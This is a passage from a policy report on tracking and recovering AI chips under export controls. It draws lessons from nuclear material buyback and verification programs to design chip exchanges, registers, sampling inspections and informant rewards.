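The price also caused trouble, because a five-year agreement raised it with inflation to about $90 per unit of enrichment work while market prices fell. USEC asked the government for $200 million and considered resigning as the buyer. According to Timbie, USEC dropped the request after officials interviewed possible replacements. From 2003, the price followed a three-year average of market prices, with a review to ensure Russia eventually received at least $7.5 billion for the enrichment.

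The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013 (Occupational Health & Safety, *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program*, 2013). By then the fuel had supplied nearly 10 percent of American electricity for two decades. The US energy secretary put Russia's revenue at about $17 billion (The Moscow Times, 2013), while a Russian estimate put the federal budget's share at $13 billion (World Nuclear News, *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work*). These figures work out to roughly $26,000 to $34,000 per kilogram of weapons uranium.

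American experts visited four Russian plants, where they measured enrichment levels and kept copies of the accounting records. At two plants, American instruments on the pipes recorded the mixing continuously. Russian inspectors could visit USEC and five American fuel factories to check that nobody used the uranium for weapons. But GAO noted that American officials had no access to the places where Russia took its warheads apart. They could confirm that Russia was diluting weapons-grade uranium, but not that it had come from warheads.

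Ukraine had 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory and wanted compensation for the uranium inside them, which it received through the same deal. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to send Ukraine reactor fuel, and Russia repaid the advance with later deliveries. Ukraine also received security assurances, which Russia later broke by invading. A holder that knows this history might prefer fuel or cash to such assurances.

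### Project Sapphire

The removal from Kazakhstan was much smaller and faster. The Soviet Union had left almost 600 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, meant for submarine fuel, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant. According to *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022), this was enough for 20 bombs. The plant was almost bankrupt, and Kazakhstan had decided not to become a nuclear power.

In September 1993, the plant's director told an American diplomat about the uranium. He disclosed the quantity and enrichment in December, but the US government took another month to respond. Some officials wanted Russia to take the uranium back to spare the United States legal and financial complications, but Russia wasn't interested.

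A team of 31 Americans arrived in October 1994 and spent four weeks packing the uranium into 448 containers. Military aircraft flew it to the United States that November, and trucks carried it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for dilution. The process took 14 months from the first conversation.

The State Department reimbursed the plant for the uranium. Kazakhstan also received medical aid, computers, patrol vehicles and equipment to protect its remaining nuclear material. The government was in an economic crisis and had no use for the uranium, so these goods were probably worth more to it.

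Transitions' *The 'Sapphire' File* reports that the team removed more uranium than the plant's inventory listed and found empty canisters with Tehran addresses. The owner's count was therefore inaccurate even though the owner cooperated. The operation also left some material in the country. The United States has since helped Kazakhstan remove or dilute another 210 kilograms, according to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*.

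### Taking back research reactor fuel

The United States and Russia have also taken back research reactor fuel that they supplied. In 2002 they began working together to return Russian-origin fuel, and they had returned more than 2,200 kilograms to Russia when the Los Alamos Daily Post published *NNSA Partnership Successfully Removes All Remaining HEU From Uzbekistan*. Removing the fuel from Uzbekistan alone took eight shipments, the last of only 5 kilograms.

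A working reactor needs new fuel before it can give up its old fuel, so engineers convert reactors to uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235, which is much harder to use in a weapon. *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), from the US Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), counts an experimental facility at Kyoto University as the 111th conversion. Japan had returned 45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the same facility. A closed reactor doesn't need new fuel, and its owner may be glad to get rid of radioactive waste that it would otherwise have to guard.

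In 2004, the United States set up the Global Threat Reduction Initiative to speed up this work. An NNSA office for removing and minimizing nuclear material has since taken over. According to NNSA (2026), the office and its predecessors have removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium since 1996. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, counts 25 countries that have given up all their highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium over the past two decades.

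| Program | Quantity | Duration | What the holder received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatons to Megawatts | 500 tonnes | 1993–2013 | $13 billion to $17 billion |
| Project Sapphire | About 600 kilograms | 14 months | Payment to the plant, plus equipment and medical aid |
| Return of Russian-supplied reactor fuel | Over 2,200 kilograms | From 2002 | Replacement fuel, or removal of waste |
| US removals, including the Global Threat Reduction Initiative | Over 7,350 kilograms, including some of the material above | From 1996 | Mostly the same |

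The program has continued in 2026. NNSA removed the last 13.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Venezuela's RV-1 reactor less than six weeks after its first site visit, and a British ship brought it to the United States in early May. The reactor had been closed since 1991, but the fuel was removed only after relations between the United States and Venezuela changed. Accounts of the fuel's origin differ. International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) names Britain as the supplier, which would mean the United States accepted fuel it had never sold. RTTNews' *US Removes Highly Enriched Uranium From Venezuela's Closed Reactor* (2026) traces the fuel to the American Atoms for Peace program.

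Japan also sent the United States 1.7 tonnes of less enriched uranium in May, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry*. Japan had agreed in 2014 to give up the highly enriched fuel from the same research site. American companies need the less enriched uranium for new reactors, so this time the United States had a commercial reason to want the shipment.

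### Holders that refuse

Iran shows the limits of these offers. Before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, it had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's security council has repeated that none of its enriched uranium will leave the country. In *Аббас Арагчи* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, Iran's foreign minister says he will discuss the stock, but only as part of a wider agreement that protects the country's interests.

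At the rate Russia received, uranium like Iran's would be worth less than $15 million, so price is evidently not the obstacle to a purchase. Iran values the uranium as leverage in negotiations and a possible route to a weapon. Iran also enriched the uranium itself, so no foreign supplier can demand it back.

A supplier's claim can be useful. When the United States let natural uranium return to Russia in 1999, American law required Russia to promise not to use it for military purposes and to ask before passing it on. US export controls similarly apply to an Nvidia chip after its sale, but they don't make the United States the chip's owner or give the country the right to have it returned.

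The material does not always have to be moved. Norway agreed in 2021 to have its highly enriched uranium diluted, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. to help rid Norway of HEU*. The nearest equivalent for chips is a retrofit.

### How far the comparison holds for chips

Two proposals come close to a chip exchange. One would recall chips to add security processors, and the other, by Scher and colleagues, would move small clusters into supervised facilities. Exchanging old chips for new ones would let owners keep their businesses running on their own premises, much as a converted reactor keeps operating at its site.

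Chips are harder to deal with than nuclear material because there are so many of them. By Kassenova's figures, about 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough for a bomb, so removing a few hundred kilograms from one building can matter a great deal, but a few hundred AI chips are a tiny part of the stock. The nuclear programs also dealt with governments and a limited number of reactors, whereas untracked chips may belong to thousands of companies. American officials could not negotiate with each company as they did with Kazakhstan, so they would need a standard offer.

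Chips also lose importance faster than nuclear material. Uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, so Venezuela's fuel was still worth collecting after 35 years. If a chip exchange took three years to negotiate, today's chips would by then provide about 6 percent of the world's computing power. Their owner would have less to offer, which is a reason to settle early.

Kazakhstan had few lawful buyers for its uranium, but a chip owner can usually find another buyer, so a government has to offer more than the market does. The government's best advantage is its control over the supply of new chips. This advantage is limited because old chips keep working without resupply, whereas a reactor needs new fuel.

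Competitors might object, as the uranium producers did. AMD could reasonably complain if the government subsidized only Nvidia's new chips, and dealers would lose money if the government sold thousands of returned chips at once. Keeping the chips off the market for ten years, as the United States did with the uranium, would amount to scrapping them.

### Exchanging 864 old chips for 80 new ones

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company has 108 servers with eight A100s each, bought from several dealers and never entered in a register. It wants newer hardware but needs an American license to import it. The United States offers B300s with the same total TPP. A B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so the number of B300s is

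864 × 4,992 / 54,000 = 79.9

The company would get 80 chips in ten servers. The table assumes 400 watts for each A100 and 1,400 for each B300, doubled to include servers and cooling.

| | What the company gives up | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 864 A100s | 80 B300s |
| Servers | 108 | 10 |
| Total TPP | 4.31 million | 4.32 million |
| Power at full load | About 690 kilowatts | About 220 kilowatts |
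| Approximate value | $2.2 million to $6.7 million | $5 million to $6 million |

The low value for the A100s uses the estimate of $2,500 per chip for the cluster on eBay, and the high value uses the $7,800 that specialist dealers charge. A company selling 864 chips at once would probably get close to the low price. If the B300 servers cost $5.5 million, the company would owe about $3.3 million after the sale. It would save roughly $330,000 a year on electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and free the space that 98 servers occupied.

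Those savings alone would not justify $3.3 million, so the license is the main incentive. The company would also get a warranty and hardware with its paperwork in order. If it could get the license anyway, it would be better off selling the A100s itself and buying whatever hardware it wanted.

Chips with equal TPP may not be equally useful. The B300's score reflects its very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which some of the company's customers may not use, so the company could fairly ask for a few more chips.

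The exchange would give the United States a clearer view of the company's computing power without increasing that power. The A100s would leave the resale market, and the B300s' identity and location could be checked. But the exchange also creates a smuggling risk. Ten B300 servers would sell for $30 million to $34 million in China, so a dishonest company could make at least $24 million by smuggling them. The A100s would be worth about $9 million there.

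Dividing the exchange into five rounds would limit the losses from downtime and cheating. In each round, the company would receive two B300 servers, move its customers to them and then ship 21 or 22 A100 servers. It would not have to switch off everything at once, which could cost it about $800,000 a month in rental income at $1.29 per chip per hour. If it cheated in the first round, it would have only two new servers. Russia and the United States limited their exposure in a similar way, with regular deliveries and payment within 60 days.

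Before the first round, inspectors would compare the A100s' serial numbers with Nvidia's records and test whether the chips work. As in a domestic buyback, only chips that the company owned before the offer should count. If some turn out to have been diverted, the company would have to notify BIS before returning them. Any lender with a claim on the servers must also agree to the return, or it might try to seize them in transit, as the Swiss company tried with Russia's uranium.

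Inspectors would then seal each shipment in Malaysia and count the chips again at a secure warehouse in the United States. Without attestation, they would have to identify the A100s by the markings on the boards. The company should be able to erase its data before shipment and receive proof that the chips arrived. Inspectors would also return to Malaysia to check that the B300s were installed and had not been moved.

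The government should not leave the exchange entirely to Nvidia, which would be selling the new servers. USEC had a similar conflict between profit and policy, and GAO criticized officials for having no plan to replace USEC, even though a presidential order required one. For chips, the government could reserve the right to supply another maker's hardware or hire an independent company to run the exchange.

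Even a fully successful exchange would cover only 864 A100s, which have the computing power of about 270 H100s. It would take more than 2,400 such exchanges to match the amount that Epoch AI estimates smugglers have diverted. Owners in China could not take part without receiving chips that export controls deny them. Inspectors could count every A100 that reached the warehouse and still not know whether the company had another 500 elsewhere.

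## Checking whether declarations are complete

If a company declares 864 chips, an inspector can visit the site, compare the serial numbers and confirm the declaration is correct. To confirm it is complete, the inspector would have to show that the company has no other chips, there or anywhere else. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, treats correctness and completeness as separate questions.

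A small sample is usually enough to test whether a declaration is correct. If a company declares 10,000 chips and 500 of them do not exist, an inspector who checks 100 entries at random has less than a 1 percent chance of missing every false one. The inspector cannot test for omitted chips this way, because he or she has no list of them to sample from.

A regulator can track chips made after a register opens by starting from the factory's output and following each sale, but for older chips it has to start from whatever owners declare. Any chips left out of those declarations will stay missing from the register, however carefully owners report later sales.

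A maker's production total allows a rough check for each model:

missing = produced − unsold − declared − scrapped

In the earlier example, a maker produced 500,000 chips of one model and owners declared 420,000. If the maker still has 5,000 and owners can document that they scrapped 25,000, then 50,000 are missing. This comparison works only if every country shares its declarations, and it does not show where the missing chips are.

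### What existing records show

Regulators can narrow the search with records that companies and governments already keep.

| Record | What it shows about old chips | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' sales records | Serial numbers, delivery dates and first customers | Later owners |
| Warranty and repair records | Who had a chip when it failed | Chips that never failed or were out of warranty |
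| Server makers' shipments | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it | Later resales and replaced boards |
| Export licenses | Approved buyers and quantities | Sales that needed no license |
| Customs data | Value and route of server shipments | Usually serial numbers; sales within a country |
| Data center power use | Roughly how much equipment is running | Idle and stored chips |
| Cloud contracts | How many chips a provider rented out, and to whom | Chips that owners use themselves |
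| On-site counts | The chips in the rooms inspected | All other buildings |

Combining the chip makers' and server makers' records is probably the best starting point, since together they trace a chip at least as far as the server's first buyer. The charges against Supermicro employees are a reason not to rely on one company's records alone.

License records can be detailed and still reveal little about where chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) points out that the approvals do not prove that every chip was delivered. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s. The records also don't cover chips that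 companies in Singapore or Malaysia bought when they did not need a license.

Customs data can reveal a gap between two countries' figures, as it did for Malaysia and China, but not which servers account for it.

Power and cloud records are better evidence of current activity than of ownership. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers both usable now, with limits. Cloud companies already record the type of chip and the hours each customer uses, but these records do not cover chips that companies run on their own premises, and nobody combines them across providers. Power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise false alarms.

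BIS already visits foreign buyers. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, and all but 54 took place after shipment. These checks cover every kind of controlled product, so presumably only some involved AI chips. They also start from a known export, so an official can find out whether 100 recorded servers arrived but has no particular reason to look for another 50 that the buyer got from a dealer.

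### Estimating the total from two lists

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many chips are on neither. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap

Suppose Nvidia's records show 80,000 H100s delivered to customers in a country, and owners there declare 70,000. If 56,000 serial numbers are on both lists, then

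(80,000 × 70,000) / 56,000 = 100,000

Owners declared 70,000 chips, including 70 percent of those on Nvidia's list. If they declared the same share of all chips, there are 100,000 in total. The declarations and Nvidia's list together cover 94,000 different chips, so an estimated 6,000 are on neither.

The method assumes that a chip on one list is no more likely than any other chip to be on the second. This is probably false for AI chips, because large companies tend both to buy directly from official suppliers and to file their declarations. The next table divides the same 80,000 and 70,000 chips by size of owner.

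| Owners | Nvidia's list | Declared | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60,000 | 60,000 | 54,000 | 66,700 |
| Small | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Sum of the two groups | 80,000 | 70,000 | 56,000 | 166,700 |
| All owners treated as one group | 80,000 | 70,000 | 56,000 | 100,000 |

The estimate for chips on neither list rises from 6,000 to about 73,000, although the lists have not changed. Most of the small owners' chips were missing from both lists, and the overlap between the lists for large owners' chips made the first estimate too low.

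The US Census Bureau checks its population count in a similar way, by comparing it with a separate survey. It estimated that the 2020 national total was only 0.24 percent too low, which was within the margin of error, but that the count had missed a net 5 percent of Hispanic residents. A chip regulator should likewise make separate estimates by size of owner, and perhaps by region and chip model.

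Errors can also make the estimate too high. If 10,000 of the chips on Nvidia's list have since left the country lawfully, that list should contain only 70,000, and the estimate drops from 100,000 to 87,500. Mistyped serial numbers also raise the estimate, because they make the overlap look smaller than it is.

No correction can account for chips that could never appear on either list. If a dealer brought in 20,000 H100s that Nvidia had sold elsewhere, and the buyers would never declare them, the estimate would be the same as if those chips did not exist. A third list, such as repair records, would help only if some of those buyers sent their chips in for repair.

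### Inspecting a random sample

Random visits give a regulator a chance of finding undeclared chips without any tip or suspicious record. Let N be the number of sites that might hold chips, d the number that hold undeclared ones, and n the number that inspectors visit. The chance of finding at least one of the d sites is

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Malaysia has 55 data center projects in operation. If three of them held undeclared chips and inspectors visited 20, they would miss all three only if all three were among the 35 sites they skipped:

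1 − (35 × 34 × 33) / (55 × 54 × 53) = 75 percent

Inspectors would have to visit 35 sites to raise the chance of finding undeclared chips above 95 percent. These figures assume that inspectors always recognize undeclared chips when they visit a site that has them. If they miss the chips one time in five, the chance of finding any in 20 visits is 65 percent.

The calculation covers only sites on the regulator's list. If the undeclared chips are in an office building that is not on it, the chance of finding them is zero. The regulator could add every building with a large power connection, but if that increased the list to 500 sites, the same 20 visits would have about a 12 percent chance of finding one of the three. It would make sense to use most visits on sites where the records disagree. The rest should still be random, because an owner with no suspicious records could otherwise expect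 no visit.

The Chip Security Act would accept "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026) criticizes this in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* because owners could prepare for a visit they expected. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason. The bill's wording would let Commerce require random audits.

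### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an initial inventory of its nuclear material that October. One of its plants, which had already closed, had produced highly enriched uranium for more than ten years without international inspection, so the IAEA had to check the plant's past output. A chip regulator would similarly have to reconstruct sales made before its register existed.

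Inspectors examined the plant's operating and accounting records and calculated how much uranium-235 had gone in and come out. At first the figures did not balance, partly because of the small amount of uranium-235 left in the waste. In 300 tonnes of waste, for example, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured concentration amounts to 30 kilograms of uranium-235, about enough for a bomb.

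In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the treaty. The government had included their uranium in its 1991 inventory without saying what it had been for. It had destroyed many of the weapon designs, but it let inspectors see the remaining records, visit former weapons sites and interview staff. That September the IAEA reported that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared amount, within the normal uncertainty of such data, and that it had found no sign of missing material. The agency did not formally conclude that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until about 2010, after South Africa had accepted broader inspections.

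South Africa was close to the best case, with a cooperative government, a few sites and detailed records, but the first assessment still took two years. Chips are easier to check in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly. But a chip regulator would deal with hundreds or thousands of owners, many of which never kept records for this purpose.

Before the Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared but did not discover a large undeclared program. In April 1991, after the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything relevant to nuclear weapons. Iraq's first declaration left out its uranium enrichment work. Inspectors found evidence of it in June, with help from satellite images and a defector, and Iraq admitted to the program in July. Iraq disclosed much more in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons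 programs, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials then handed over more than half a million pages of documents.

So inspectors could verify every item Iraq had declared and still miss most of what mattered. Later they faced the opposite problem, because Iraq had destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records and could not prove that they were gone. In January 2003, the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq's papers left 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for. After the invasion that March, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of chemical weapons.

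A chip regulator will face similar doubts about serial numbers that nobody declares. An undeclared H100 could be in a smuggler's warehouse, or it could have failed in 2024 and gone to a recycler. The regulator should treat an undeclared serial number as a reason to ask questions rather than proof of a violation.

### Rewards for informants

Insiders exposed much of what Iraq had left out of its declarations. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for checking AI agreements too, including claims about chip production. A technician who installs servers may know about chips that don't appear in any record the regulator can see.

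The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people for information about export control violations. An informant would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fine the government collects if the Commerce Department did not already have the information from another source. Commerce would have 120 days from enactment to set up the program and 60 days to decide whether each report is credible. Informants could stay anonymous at first but might have to identify themselves to collect an award.

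People who are not US citizens would qualify for awards, which matters because most of the relevant witnesses probably live in Asia. The bill would also bar employers from retaliating and let dismissed informants sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Those suits would go to US courts, so they may be of little use to a technician in Malaysia. Compliance staff and auditors, who often know most about a company's inventory, could usually claim an award only after reporting the problem internally and waiting 120 days.

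Suppose a tip leads BIS to a company with 20 diverted servers worth $5 million. If BIS collects a fine of twice their value, the informant receives $1 million to $3 million. But the bill bases awards only on fines, so the informant gets nothing if the company has no money and the government merely confiscates the servers, which would be common in China. A tip about undeclared but lawfully bought chips would also earn nothing, unless failing to declare them violated US export law. Malaysia would have to offer its own reward for tips about chips missing from a Malaysian register.

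The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson had introduced a House version in December 2025 (Edwards, *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*, 2025), but the House does not appear to have voted on it. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) lists three chip bills for the defense package, but not this one. If the bill has not passed by the time the new Congress takes office on 3 January (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

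Similar American programs have produced useful information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also pays 10 to 30 percent, had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024. The Internal Revenue Service paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker. His disclosures helped start the investigation that led thousands of Americans to report hidden accounts. He also went to prison for his part in the scheme, which may have discouraged other insiders from coming forward.

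Large awards do not prove that the money caused people to come forward. Better evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where a federal law often entitles informants to a share of what the government recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

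Informants often wait years for payment. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a program that pays fraud informants when prosecutors file charges. The awards are only $10,000 to $30,000, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026), and the program covers health care and government benefits rather than exports. A chip program could pay a modest sum when officials find the chips and a percentage of any fine they later collect. This would also reward tips that lead only to a seizure.

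BIS would need enough staff to read the tips it received. The SEC got more than 24,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, over 14,000 of them from two people. The Senate bill would let Commerce block people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible.

### How much would remain unaccounted for

Recent papers on verifying AI agreements mostly recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart would first locate existing chips through owners' reports and physical inspections, then monitor them with security cameras or location checks. They think secret data centers may be hard to detect, whereas few companies make AI chips. Inspections could begin immediately, but many of the more technical methods Scher and Thiergart discuss need years of development.

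Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about timing. On-chip meters that count operations could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, and by then most of today's chips will matter much less. He argues that regulators should aim for IAEA-style assurance, in which tampering leaves evidence, rather than tamper-proof hardware.

None of the three papers gives a firm figure for the computing power that would be missing from a register. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that governments could still control the most powerful models despite small gaps. It also proposes that national intelligence agencies look for violations, as they do with nuclear programs.

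Whether a small remainder matters depends on the size of the training run that governments want to prevent. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290,000 chip-days:

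10²⁵ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 290,000

A training run that would take 100 undeclared H100s eight years would take 10,000 of them 29 days. Those 10,000 chips are 0.05 percent of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, so a register could be 99.95 percent complete and still miss enough chips for such a run. A run 50 times larger would take the same 10,000 chips about four years, which supports the view that small gaps are tolerable if governments care only about the largest models.

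This assumes that one group controls the missing chips and can use them together. The chips do not all have to be in the same building. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, and that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers as well.
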